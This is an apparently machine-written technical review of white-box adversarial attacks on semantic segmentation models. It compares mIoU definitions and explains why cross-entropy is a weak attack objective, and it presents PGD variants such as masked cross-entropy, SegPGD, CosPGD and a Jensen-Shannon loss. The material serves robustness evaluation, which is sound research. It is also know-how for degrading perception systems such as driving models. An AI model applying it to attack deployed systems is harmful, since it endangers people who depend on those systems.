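# Adversarial attacks on semantic segmentation that target mean intersection-over-union

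## Segmentation models, mean IoU and adversarial attacks

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label, such as road, sky or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Researchers develop segmentation models for automated driving, robotics, video surveillance and medical imaging. An adversarial attack adds a small, computed change to the image, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the model label many pixels wrongly. Engineers attack their own models to measure how far the output can degrade, and they usually report the result as mean intersection-over-union (mIoU), the standard score for segmentation. However, most of these attacks maximise pixel-wise cross-entropy, the loss that training minimises. An attack can greatly increase cross-entropy without lowering mIoU as far as possible, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

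### From pixels to labels

A typical segmentation network compresses the image into a coarse grid of features and then upsamples that grid to the original resolution. For each pixel it outputs one number per class. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any real value. For a street photograph of 1024 × 512 pixels and a list of 19 classes, the network produces about ten million of them. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits $u_1, \dots, u_K$ of one pixel into probabilities that are positive and add up to one:

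$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{u_j}}$$

Suppose a pixel has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for road, pavement and pedestrian. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The argmax operation then selects the class with the largest value, so the pixel is labelled road. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so applying the argmax to logits or probabilities gives the same label. The label contains no other information about the scores, so a pixel with a road probability of 0.51 gets the same label as one with 0.99.

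Each output depends on a patch of the input, and the patches of nearby pixels overlap. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* that an attacker therefore cannot choose the perturbation for each pixel separately. A segmentation model makes hundreds of thousands of predictions per image, compared with one for an image classifier, and a change that flips the prediction for one pixel may push its neighbour's back towards the right answer.

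### Pixel accuracy and IoU

Evaluators compare the predicted label map with the ground truth, the labels that human annotators drew. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the two agree. IoU works class by class. For the class pedestrian, true positives (TP) are pedestrian pixels that the model labels pedestrian, false positives (FP) are pixels of other classes that it labels pedestrian, and false negatives (FN) are pedestrian pixels that it labels as something else. Then

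$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

The IoU for a class is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. mIoU is the average IoU over all classes. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) count true positives, false positives and false negatives over the whole test set before dividing. An evaluator can also compute a score for each image first, and this choice affects the design of an attack.

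Take an image of 100 pixels, 90 of road and 10 of pedestrian, which a model labels perfectly. Two attacks each flip ten pixels.

| Attack | Pixel accuracy | Road IoU | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 road pixels become pedestrian | 90% | 80/90 = 88.9% | 10/20 = 50.0% | 69.4% |
| 10 pedestrian pixels become road | 90% | 90/100 = 90.0% | 0/10 = 0.0% | 45.0% |

Pixel accuracy is the same in both rows, but mIoU differs by more than 24 points, and the greater weight of small classes is only part of the reason. Every wrong pixel counts twice in the formula, as a false negative for its true class and as a false positive for the class it is assigned to. After a single flip the two attacks are almost level, with an mIoU of 94.9% for the first and 94.5% for the second, but the gap widens with more flips. False positives only enlarge the denominator of the pedestrian IoU, so each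 one lowers it by less than the one before. Even if all 90 road pixels were labelled pedestrian, the pedestrian IoU would still be 10%. False negatives reduce the numerator, and ten of them bring the pedestrian IoU to zero.

The two scores also diverge on real benchmarks. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) reports pixel accuracies of 71.3% and 71.0% for two early networks, FCN-8s and SegNet, but mIoUs of 29.4% and 21.6%. Pixel accuracy mostly reflects how well a model handles the few classes, such as wall and floor, that fill far more of the images than the rest. mIoU gives every class equal weight, but as Cordts and colleagues note, objects that cover a large area still dominate the IoU of their class, so one car close to the camera can outweigh several in the distance.

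### The attacker and the PGD step

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what the attacker wants and how much of the image may change. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set out the usual distinctions in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it, whereas a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Attacks on mIoU are mostly white-box and untargeted, since the evaluator owns the model and wants to know its worst-case performance.

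The radius is the largest amount by which a perturbation may change any single colour value. Evaluators write it as a fraction such as 8/255 because ordinary image files store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the radius. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) also requires the result to remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1 after rescaling. A radius of 8/255 remains common. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026), for example, uses it and reports mIoU.

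Within these limits the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, an untargeted attacker uses it to climb. Starting from the image, or from a random point within the radius, the attacker repeats the step

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $x^{(t)}$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the ground truth, $L$ the objective to maximise, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection. One step has four parts:

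1. The attacker computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to the image, while the weights of the model stay fixed. For every colour value this shows whether a small increase would raise or lower $L$.
2. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. If $L$ is close to linear nearby, moving every value by the full step gives the largest gain that the limit on colour values permits.
3. Every colour value moves by $\alpha$ in its direction.
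4. The projection returns any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted one.

Suppose a colour value starts at 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, the radius is 8 and the step size is 2, and after some steps the value is 107. A positive gradient raises it to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one such step, with a step size equal to the radius.

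Much of PGD's reputation comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). Working with classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find a much higher loss. This result concerns maximising $L$ for a model with a single output and does not establish what $L$ should be when the score of interest is mIoU.

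### Why mIoU needs a surrogate objective

The negative of mIoU doesn't work as the loss $L$, because the argmax makes its gradient zero almost everywhere. If the pedestrian logit of the earlier pixel with logits 2, 1 and 0 rises from 0 to 0.5, the label is still road, so the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives stay the same, and so does mIoU. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so it would leave the image where it started. At an exact tie between two classes, where a label flips, mIoU can jump and has no gradient. Pixel accuracy fails as a loss for the same reasons.

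An attacker who wants to use gradients therefore needs a surrogate objective, a differentiable function of the logits or probabilities that rises, as far as possible, when the score falls. (A surrogate model, by contrast, is a network whose internals the attacker can access and use to prepare images against another network whose internals are hidden. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls it the source model.) The usual surrogate objective for segmentation is the cross-entropy averaged over pixels, where a pixel whose true class has probability $p_y$ contributes $-\log p_y$. This is about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.01, and it keeps growing as $p_y$ falls further after the predicted label has flipped.

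How closely a surrogate follows the score has to be tested empirically. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) proposed their own surrogate in *Houdini* and observed that traditional surrogates have no known guarantee of following the score in tasks like segmentation, and that a high correlation is the most one can expect. An attack may do very well on its surrogate and still miss a perturbation within the same radius that would reduce mIoU far more.

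*SegPAR* (2026) describes a black-box attack that changes only a small number of pixels and uses only the model's predicted labels, not its gradients. Because mIoU is hard to optimise directly in this setting too, the attack maximises the share of pixels whose predicted label changes. That share is 10% for both attacks in the road example, so this proxy doesn't distinguish the attack that lowers mIoU by 55 points from the one that lowers it by 31.

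### Datasets, early attacks and adversarial training

Three datasets recur in this literature. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, reviews PASCAL VOC, which consists of Flickr photographs with labels for 20 object classes and a background class. ADE20K covers a much wider range of scenes. It has 20,210 training and 2,000 validation images, and its benchmark uses the 150 classes that fill the most pixels. Cityscapes contains street scenes, mainly from German cities. It has 5,000 finely labelled images (2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing), and its benchmark uses 19 classes.

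The significance of a 15% mIoU after an attack depends on the dataset. On ADE20K, it would be about half of what FCN-8s achieved on clean images. On Cityscapes, it would be only slightly above the roughly 10% that Cordts and colleagues obtained by predicting the most frequent label at each position, regardless of the image. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) accounts for differences in clean performance between models by reporting the IoU on attacked images divided by the IoU on clean ones.

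The first attacks designed for segmentation date from 2017, and several had narrower aims than lowering a score. In March, *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Fischer, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) hid pedestrians in Cityscapes. At a radius of about 10/255, over 85% of person pixels changed label while over 97% of background pixels kept theirs. Also in March, *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Dense Adversary Generation, which assigns each class a random wrong label and, at every step, works only on the pixels that the model still gets right. It cut one network's mIoU from 65.49% to 4.09%. The same perturbations in shuffled order left it at 65.47%, so the damage came from their pattern, not their size. In April, Metzen and colleagues introduced a single perturbation that fools a model on many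 different images. They also removed pixels from the loss, once these had reached the target label with a confidence above 0.75. In November, Arnab and colleagues made the first broad comparison, with eight architectures and radii from 0.25/255 to 32/255. They used plain cross-entropy, and their rule for the number of steps gave an iterative attack at 8/255 ten steps, whereas recent comparisons allow 300. A year later, *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) proposed a defence that segments overlapping patches of an image separately and flags the image if the labels disagree. It detected the attacks they tried almost perfectly.

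Xiao and colleagues also considered adversarial training hard to adapt to segmentation. Adversarial training attacks the model throughout training and fits its weights to the perturbed images, so that the loss stays low even under the worst perturbation the attack can find. Later researchers did apply it to segmentation, and the resulting models most need their robustness checked, because a weak attack makes them seem more robust than they are.

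Early evaluations overstated the robustness of segmentation models. According to *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026), attacks that reused PGD from classification without adapting it created the mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers, and stronger attacks later removed the difference. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) re-tested a number of well-known robust models with a larger set of attacks and found most of the models far more sensitive than earlier reports had suggested. No single attack was enough to show this, because different models were often vulnerable to different attacks.

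## Choosing which mean IoU to attack

Researchers use the name mIoU for several scores, so an attacker must choose which one to lower. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual one to the PASCAL VOC challenge. In 2007 the organisers scored entries by class-balanced accuracy, which is the accuracy on each class's own pixels, averaged over classes. That score does not account for false positives, so in 2008 they replaced it with an mIoU based on pixel counts from the whole test set. Many later benchmarks adopted the same rule. The best attack on this version is not always the best attack on an mIoU computed image by image.

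### Dataset mIoU and image-wise mIoU

Take a test set of $N$ images and $K$ classes, and let $TP_{cn}$, $FP_{cn}$ and $FN_{cn}$ be the counts for class $c$ in image $n$. Dataset mIoU adds up the counts over all images before dividing:

$$\text{mIoU}_{\text{dataset}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{n} TP_{cn}}{\sum_{n}\left(TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}\right)}$$

Image-wise mIoU divides within each image and averages afterwards:

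$$\text{mIoU}_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K_n}\sum_{c}\frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}}$$

Here $K_n$ is the number of classes counted in image $n$, and the inner sum runs over those classes. Halmosi and colleagues call the two scores CmIoU and NmIoU.

Suppose two images each contain one car. The model finds all 900 pixels of the car in the first image and misses all 100 pixels of the car in the second, with no false positives. The pooled IoU for cars is 900/1,000, or 90%, while the image scores of 100% and 0% average to 50%. If an attack instead makes the model miss the large car and find the small one, the pooled IoU drops to 10%, but the image-wise average is still 50%. An attacker who wants to lower dataset mIoU should therefore target the large car. For image-wise mIoU, making the model miss the small car lowers the score by the same amount and requires only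 a ninth as many misclassified pixels.

Wang and colleagues also use a version in between, which averages each class's IoU over the images that contain the class, then averages the results over all classes. This gives every class the same weight, whereas image-wise mIoU gives common classes more weight because they enter the averages of more images. With this version, if only one test image contains a train, that image alone determines the score for trains.

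Robust scores measured with dataset mIoU can be compared with the clean scores in the literature. Halmosi and colleagues favour reporting image-wise mIoU as well, since adversarial attacks aim to cause errors on individual images, and the two scores can differ greatly on robust models. Assessing what an attacker could do to a single photograph requires the image-wise score.

### Why dataset mIoU cannot be attacked one image at a time

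Image-wise mIoU is an average with one term per image. Perturbing an image changes only that image's term, so an attacker can minimise the average by minimising each term separately. This doesn't work for dataset mIoU, because every image adds to the same numerators and denominators.

For example, suppose an image contains 200 car pixels, all labelled correctly, and the attacker has two perturbations to choose from. Perturbation A makes the model miss 100 of the car pixels. Perturbation B leaves the car intact but makes the model label 150 other pixels as car. The better choice for lowering the pooled car IoU depends on the other images:

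| State of the other images | Car IoU after A | Car IoU after B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 car pixels, all found | 1,100/1,200 = 91.7% | 1,200/1,350 = 88.9% |
| 1,000 car pixels, 100 found | 200/1,200 = 16.7% | 300/1,350 = 22.2% |

B is better until the attacker has damaged the model's segmentation of the other images, after which A is better. Because the better choice depends on the other images, Croce and colleagues call direct optimisation of dataset mIoU intractable, and instead attack an upper bound that splits into a separate term for each image. The same dependence complicates choosing between several finished attacks on each image.

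The images affect one another only through two totals per class, the pooled true positives and the pooled union (the denominator of the IoU). An attacker who can estimate these totals in advance and treat them as fixed can again attack each image separately.

An attacker could also lower image-wise mIoU and hope that dataset mIoU follows. The evidence is mixed and comes from training, where the aim is to raise the score. Berman, Rannen Triki and Blaschko, in *The Lovász-Softmax loss*, found that networks trained for image-wise mIoU generally had a lower dataset mIoU than networks trained with cross-entropy. They attribute most of the difference between the two scores to classes that are absent from an image. Wang and colleagues, who leave such classes out of their image-wise score, found less conflict between the two scores. Adding a loss for image-wise mIoU to cross-entropy changed dataset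 mIoU from 80.67% to 80.29% on Cityscapes and from 45.01% to 45.83% on ADE20K. A loss for dataset mIoU did better on both, with 81.22% and 47.21%.

### The effect of one flipped pixel

Suppose an attack changes one pixel of class $s$ from its correct label to the wrong label $t$. Let $U_s$ and $U_t$ be the unions of the two classes before the change.

For class $s$, a true positive becomes a false negative. The numerator falls by one and the union stays the same, so the IoU of $s$ falls by exactly $1/U_s$. Class $t$ gains a false positive, which leaves its numerator unchanged and increases its union by one:

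$$\frac{TP_t}{U_t} - \frac{TP_t}{U_t+1} = \frac{\text{IoU}_t}{U_t+1} \approx \frac{\text{IoU}_t}{U_t}$$

No other class changes. Dividing by the number of classes gives the total effect:

$$\Delta\,\text{mIoU} \approx -\frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{1}{U_s} + \frac{\text{IoU}_t}{U_t}\right)$$

The first term is largest for pixels of classes with a small union. These are mostly classes that cover few pixels, although a rare class can have a large union if the model predicts it far too often. The second term depends on the wrong label $t$. It is largest when $t$ is a small class that the model still segments well, and zero when the IoU of $t$ is already zero.

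Consider a benchmark with 19 classes, in which road has a union of 1,000,000 pixels and an IoU of 95%, car a union of 100,000 and an IoU of 90%, and rider a union of 10,000 and an IoU of 60%. The table gives the effect of flipping 1,000 correct pixels, in percentage points:

| Flip | Loss for the true class | Loss for the assigned class | Fall in mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road to car | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
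| Road to rider | 0.10 | 5.45 | 0.29 |
| Rider to road | 10.00 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Rider to car | 10.00 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

The flips in all four rows change pixel accuracy by the same amount, but flipping rider pixels to road lowers mIoU about ten times as much as flipping road pixels to car. Flipping road pixels to rider lowers mIoU more than five times as much as flipping them to car. An objective that only pushes pixels away from their true class does not control which wrong class the model assigns.

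The choice of wrong label affects mIoU even after a pixel has been misclassified. If the model already predicts car for the 1,000 road pixels, changing the prediction to rider lowers mIoU by a further 0.24 points. Changing it from rider to car raises mIoU by the same amount, so a step of the attack can raise mIoU while pixel accuracy stays constant.

The formula also holds for image-wise mIoU, with the unions taken within the image and $NK_n$ in place of $K$, as long as both classes count toward that image's mean IoU. A pixel then matters most if its class covers a small area of that image, so a distant car of 100 pixels is a valuable target even if cars fill millions of pixels in other images.

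### Background pixels

Datasets treat background differently. In PASCAL VOC, background is a class like any other. Cityscapes has a void label for pixels outside its evaluation classes, and evaluators normally exclude these pixels. ADE20K has pixels outside its 150 benchmark classes, which an evaluator can ignore or treat as a 151st class.

Croce and colleagues argue for counting background in robustness tests, because a real attacker has no reason to spare background pixels and a model should withstand attacks on them too. Even without an attack, including the background class lowers the scores of their normally trained ADE20K model, from 80.2% to 75.5% for pixel accuracy and from 43.8% to 41.1% for mIoU.

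On PASCAL VOC, where background makes up 74% of the validation pixels, Halmosi and colleagues scored their models with and without the background. For a normally trained PSPNet, a common segmentation network, leaving out the background raised clean dataset mIoU from 68.87% to 78.84% but lowered clean image-wise mIoU from 70.70% to 43.41%. Dataset mIoU rose because excluding background pixels also removes many false positives. When a model paints a dog slightly too large, for example, most of the extra pixels lie on the background. Image-wise mIoU probably fell because each image contains few classes. If a photograph shows a single object, background accounts for half of the average and is usually the easier class to segment.

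Including the background class in pixel accuracy can hide how badly a model fails under attack. Halmosi and colleagues also attacked a PSPNet trained entirely on adversarial images. Its pixel accuracy was 46.15% with the background and only 9.06% without it. Dataset mIoU was low in both cases, at 5.88% and 4.98%.

The objective should cover the same pixels as the score. If an evaluator excludes background from the score but not from the objective, the attack is partly optimised for pixels that don't count. In the PASCAL VOC tests by Halmosi and colleagues, the attacks that maximise damage within a fixed radius included background pixels in their objective, so an attack aimed only at the objects might lower the foreground scores further.

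### Classes absent from an image

If an image contains no train and the model predicts none, the IoU for train in that image is 0/0. This happens often in image-wise scoring. Wang and colleagues report that an average image contains 63% of the classes in Cityscapes, 12% of those in PASCAL VOC and under 6% of those in ADE20K, or about eight of 150.

The evaluator also has to decide how to score a class that is missing from an image's ground truth, such as a train the model predicts where there is none. Wang and colleagues leave such a class out of the image's average. They contrast this with a 2013 definition by Csurka, Larlus and Perronnin, which scores the class as zero if the model predicts it and leaves it out otherwise. Berman and colleagues set 0/0 to 1, so a class absent from both the ground truth and the prediction counts as perfect.

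Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a four-pixel image from a dataset with six classes. The true classes are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the model predicts 0, 2, 1 and 3. Classes 0 and 1 each have an IoU of 50%.

| Convention | Absent from both | Predicted but absent from the ground truth | mIoU of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Left out | Left out | 50% |
| Csurka, Larlus and Perronnin | Left out | 0 | 25% |
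| Berman and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The first and last rows agree only by coincidence, because the perfect scores for classes 4 and 5 offset the zeros for classes 2 and 3.

The gap is large on real data. Wang and colleagues scored the same type of network, without any attack, under their own convention and the 2013 one, using the version of mIoU that averages each class over images first. On PASCAL VOC, mIoU was 79.07% under their convention and 62.30% under the 2013 one. On ADE20K, it was 46.52% and 20.23%, respectively.

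The convention also changes what an attack should do. Suppose a 512 × 512 image from ADE20K contains eight classes, all segmented perfectly, and an attacker causes one pixel to be assigned to each of the 142 absent classes. This changes about 0.05% of the pixels. The image's mIoU falls from 100% to about 5% under the 2013 convention, and also with 0/0 set to 1, but hardly changes under the convention of Wang and colleagues. A very low image-wise mIoU may therefore reflect a few scattered errors in an image whose objects are all still segmented almost perfectly.

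Wang and colleagues defend their convention by arguing that overlooking a car is worse than inventing a few car pixels, and that each invented pixel already counts as a false negative for its true class. This is a drawback in robustness tests, because if an attack makes a pedestrian appear on an empty road, the score counts the invented pixels only as missed road pixels. Dataset mIoU also counts them against the pedestrian class, and a single stray pixel barely affects it, as Berman and colleagues point out. The 0/0 case can still arise for dataset mIoU when an evaluator attacks a small subset of the images to save time and some classes do not occur in that subset.

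### Ground truth or the clean prediction as reference

Evaluators normally compare the attacked output with the ground truth, but they can also compare it with the model's own output on the clean image, as tests of the Segment Anything Model (SAM) do. SAM takes an image and a prompt, such as a point, and returns a mask of the object at that point without a class label. *Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) computes the IoU between the masks before and after the attack, then averages over image-prompt pairs. The paper also calls this average mIoU, although it involves neither classes nor ground truth. At a radius of 8/255, one FGSM step reduced this mIoU from 100% to 48.1%, and ten PGD steps reduced it to 4.9%.

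IoU measured against the clean prediction starts at 100% for every model, good or poor, because without an attack the two masks are identical. It measures how much an attack changes the prediction, which can differ from how much the attack reduces accuracy. Suppose a model finds only the left half of an object, and an attack moves the mask to the right half. The IoU with the ground truth is 50% before and after the attack, while the IoU with the clean prediction falls from 100% to zero. An attack that corrects one of the model's mistakes also lowers the IoU with the clean prediction.

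The clean prediction is still a useful reference when the images are unlabelled, as is usual for a real attacker. Because the score is an average of separate terms, the attacker can also optimise it one image-prompt pair at a time.

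## Why cross-entropy is a weak attack objective

Cross-entropy averaged over pixels has two faults as an objective for lowering mIoU. Most of its gradient comes from pixels the model already misclassifies, and it weights every pixel equally regardless of class, although flipping a pixel of a rare class can lower mIoU ten times as much as flipping one of a common class. Researchers have proposed several replacements that shift weight away from misclassified pixels, with different side effects, but almost all of them ignore class.

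### The gradient of cross-entropy

A PGD step follows the gradient of the objective with respect to the image. When the objective is a sum over pixels, the chain rule turns this gradient into a sum over pixels as well:

$$\nabla_x \sum_a L(u_a, y_a) = \sum_a \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{ak}}\, \nabla_x u_{ak}$$

Here $u_{ak}$ is the logit of class $k$ at pixel $a$. The factor $\nabla_x u_{ak}$ describes how the logit responds to the image and depends only on the network. The factor $\partial L/\partial u_{ak}$ depends on the objective, so an attacker can change how much each pixel contributes to the gradient by choosing a different $L$.

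For one pixel, cross-entropy is $-\log p_y = -u_y + \log \sum_j e^{u_j}$, and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_y} = -(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y)$$

Raising the loss means lowering the true-class logit and raising the others. The derivatives for the wrong classes add up to $1-p_y$, so this quantity sets the scale of the pixel's whole contribution. Writing $p$ for the probability of the true class, Croce and colleagues prove that the squared length of the gradient over all $K$ logits satisfies

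$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p)^2 + (1-p)$$

The squared length equals $(1-p)^2$ plus the squares of the wrong-class probabilities. Those squares have their smallest sum when the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound holds because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. Both bounds rise as $p$ falls, as the following values for 19 classes show:

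| True-class probability $p$ | Loss | Gradient on the true-class logit | Bounds on the squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 (confidently right) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 to 0.001 |
| 0.5 (borderline) | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.26 to 0.75 |
| 0.001 (confidently wrong) | 6.91 | 0.999 | 1.05 to 2.00 |

A confidently wrong pixel has about a thousand times the weight of a confidently right one in the cross-entropy gradient. PGD uses only the sign of the summed gradient, so these relative weights determine the direction of the step. Suppose that raising one colour value by one unit lowers the true-class logit of 500 confidently right pixels by 0.01 each, raises that of one confidently wrong pixel by 0.01, and leaves all other logits unchanged. The 500 pixels contribute $500 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.005$ to the gradient, and the wrong pixel contributes $-0.999 \times 0.01 = -0.00999$. The sum is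 negative, so PGD lowers the colour value. This makes the wrong prediction slightly more wrong, but it also makes the 500 correct predictions more secure. Without the wrong pixel, the sum would be positive and PGD would raise the colour value by the same amount.

The loss value is also misleading. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few pixels with a tiny $p$ can dominate the average, as Matyasko and colleagues point out. Lowering $p$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 on one already misclassified pixel adds 6.9 to the total loss. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 on ten pixels, which misclassifies them all if a single other class has the remaining probability, adds only 4.1.

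The same weighting is useful in training, because the optimiser has to correct the misclassified pixels. An attack reverses the direction of the step but keeps the weights. This matters little in image classification, where the attacker succeeds once the single prediction flips. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, observe that a higher loss makes misclassification more likely for a classifier, but that a segmentation model's loss can grow without any additional pixel changing its predicted label. They therefore tracked the share of misclassified pixels alongside the loss. During their attack on an adversarially trained PSPNet on PASCAL VOC, misclassified pixels accounted for most of the loss.

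### Separating right and wrong pixels

The simplest correction is masked cross-entropy (MCE), which counts only pixels that the model still labels correctly:

$$L_{\text{MCE}} = \mathbb{1}[\arg\max_j u_j = y]\cdot(-\log p)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example with 501 pixels, the mask removes the misclassified pixel, so the step goes in the useful direction. Dense Adversary Generation, the 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues, already used a loss based on the margin between logits and applied it only to pixels that were still classified correctly. Croce and colleagues brought masked cross-entropy to untargeted attacks within a fixed radius.

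The mask makes the objective discontinuous because it removes misclassified pixels from the loss. As a pixel approaches the boundary with a single rival class, its loss climbs to 0.69, then drops to zero when the label flips. Each flip therefore lowers the loss that the attacker is trying to maximise. The masked loss is highest when every pixel is still correct but about to flip.

This matters for APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size according to whether the objective has been rising. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when they compute the gradient, not to the loss value that APGD monitors. This removes the sudden drops, but misclassified pixels can still dominate the monitored value.

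Masking can also let later steps undo earlier successes. Suppose a step pushes a pixel from $p = 0.51$ to $0.49$, which flips its label. The pixel now has zero weight, so the loss doesn't penalize a next step that raises $p$ to 0.52 while flipping other pixels. The pixel then re-enters the loss, and the attack may have to flip it again. Croce and colleagues warn that such reversals can cause oscillation. In their targeted attack, Metzen and colleagues drop a pixel only after it passes a confidence threshold, which reduces this risk.

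Black-box attacks face a similar problem. *SegPAR* shows that a simple reward for changed labels also rewards the attack when a misclassified pixel returns to its true class. *SegPAR* also treats a change from one wrong class to another as wasted. This makes sense for pixel accuracy but not always for mIoU, because the choice of wrong class affects the score.

SegPGD, the attack by Gu and colleagues, uses a mask that gradually fades. At step $t$ of $T$, the attacker does the following:

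1. Run the model on the current image and divide the pixels into correct and misclassified ones.
2. Compute the weight $\lambda(t) = (t-1)/(2T)$.
3. Multiply the cross-entropy of correct pixels by $1-\lambda(t)$ and that of misclassified pixels by $\lambda(t)$.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step on the weighted sum.

In the first step $\lambda$ is zero, so only correctly classified pixels count. Halfway through, they have a weight of about 0.75 and misclassified pixels 0.25. By the end both weights are close to 0.5, and the objective is almost plain cross-entropy, up to a constant factor that doesn't change the gradient's sign.

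Gu and colleagues start with the correctly classified pixels because small perturbations rarely repair the mistakes that a model makes on the clean image, so the first step can safely leave out the misclassified ones. Later, many of the misclassified pixels are ones that the attack has flipped, and some of these may revert if the objective neglects them. In their experiments, the linear schedule lowered mIoU further than the constant values of $\lambda$ they tried, including zero. Two curved schedules with the same endpoints worked about as well as the linear one. They call their argument a convergence analysis, but it's an informal explanation supported by loss curves and doesn't prove that SegPGD reaches a better solution.

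The fading weight also shrinks the discontinuity. When a pixel flips, its contribution drops by $1-2\lambda$ times its cross-entropy. For a borderline pixel, this drop is 0.69 at the start, 0.35 halfway through and almost nothing at the end. But as the discontinuity disappears, the original fault returns. In the last steps, a confidently wrong pixel again has almost a thousand times the weight of a confidently right one.

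### Smooth weights

An objective can also reduce a pixel's weight gradually as its true-class probability falls, without checking the predicted label. CosPGD, introduced in *CosPGD* (2023), multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the model's output and the one-hot vector of the true class, which is 1 for that class and 0 for all others. With softmax probabilities, the weight is

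$$w = \frac{p}{\|\mathbf{p}\|_2}$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ is the vector of all class probabilities. The weight is close to 1 for a confidently right pixel and close to 0 for a confidently wrong one. If one rival class holds all the remaining probability, a borderline pixel has a weight of 0.71.

Implementations of CosPGD can give the same pixel different weights. Croce and colleagues, who re-implemented the attack after contacting its authors, describe a version that applies the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-u})$ to each logit separately, while the later version of *CosPGD* uses softmax. Take a pixel with a true-class logit of 12 and two other logits of 5. Softmax gives the true class a probability of 0.998 and the pixel a weight of almost 1. The sigmoid brings all three values close to 1, so the weight is only 0.58. Subtracting 10 from every logit raises the sigmoid weight to almost 1, although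 the softmax probabilities and the predicted label stay the same.

The attacker should also treat $w$ as a constant when computing the gradient. For small $p$, the weighted cross-entropy is roughly $-p\log p$, which shrinks as $p$ approaches zero. If the gradient passes through the weight, maximising the weighted cross-entropy can therefore push misclassified pixels back towards their true class. With a single rival class, this happens whenever $p$ is below about 0.41.

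Other objectives build the weighting into the loss itself. Consider any loss $\ell(p)$ that depends only on the true-class probability. Since softmax gives $\partial p/\partial u_y = p(1-p)$, the size of the gradient on the true-class logit is

$$|\ell'(p)|\; p\,(1-p)$$

For cross-entropy, $|\ell'(p)| = 1/p$, which cancels the factor $p$ and leaves $1-p$. A loss whose slope grows more slowly than $1/p$ cancels only part of that factor, so its gradient vanishes as $p$ approaches zero.

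The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence has this property. It measures how far apart two probability distributions are by comparing each with their average. Croce and colleagues use it to compare the model's probabilities with the one-hot vector of the true class. In that case it simplifies to

$$L_{\text{JS}} = \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p\log p - (1+p)\log(1+p)\,\right]$$

The loss rises from 0 at $p = 1$ to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ at $p = 0$, so no pixel can dominate the total. The gradient on the true-class logit has size

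$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,(1-p)\log\frac{1+p}{p}$$

The logarithm grows as $p$ falls, but the factor $p$ shrinks faster, so their product tends to zero. The gradient is largest at $p \approx 0.32$. With a single strong rival class, a pixel at this probability has already flipped but is close enough to the boundary to revert, so the JS objective keeps pushing it away from the boundary.

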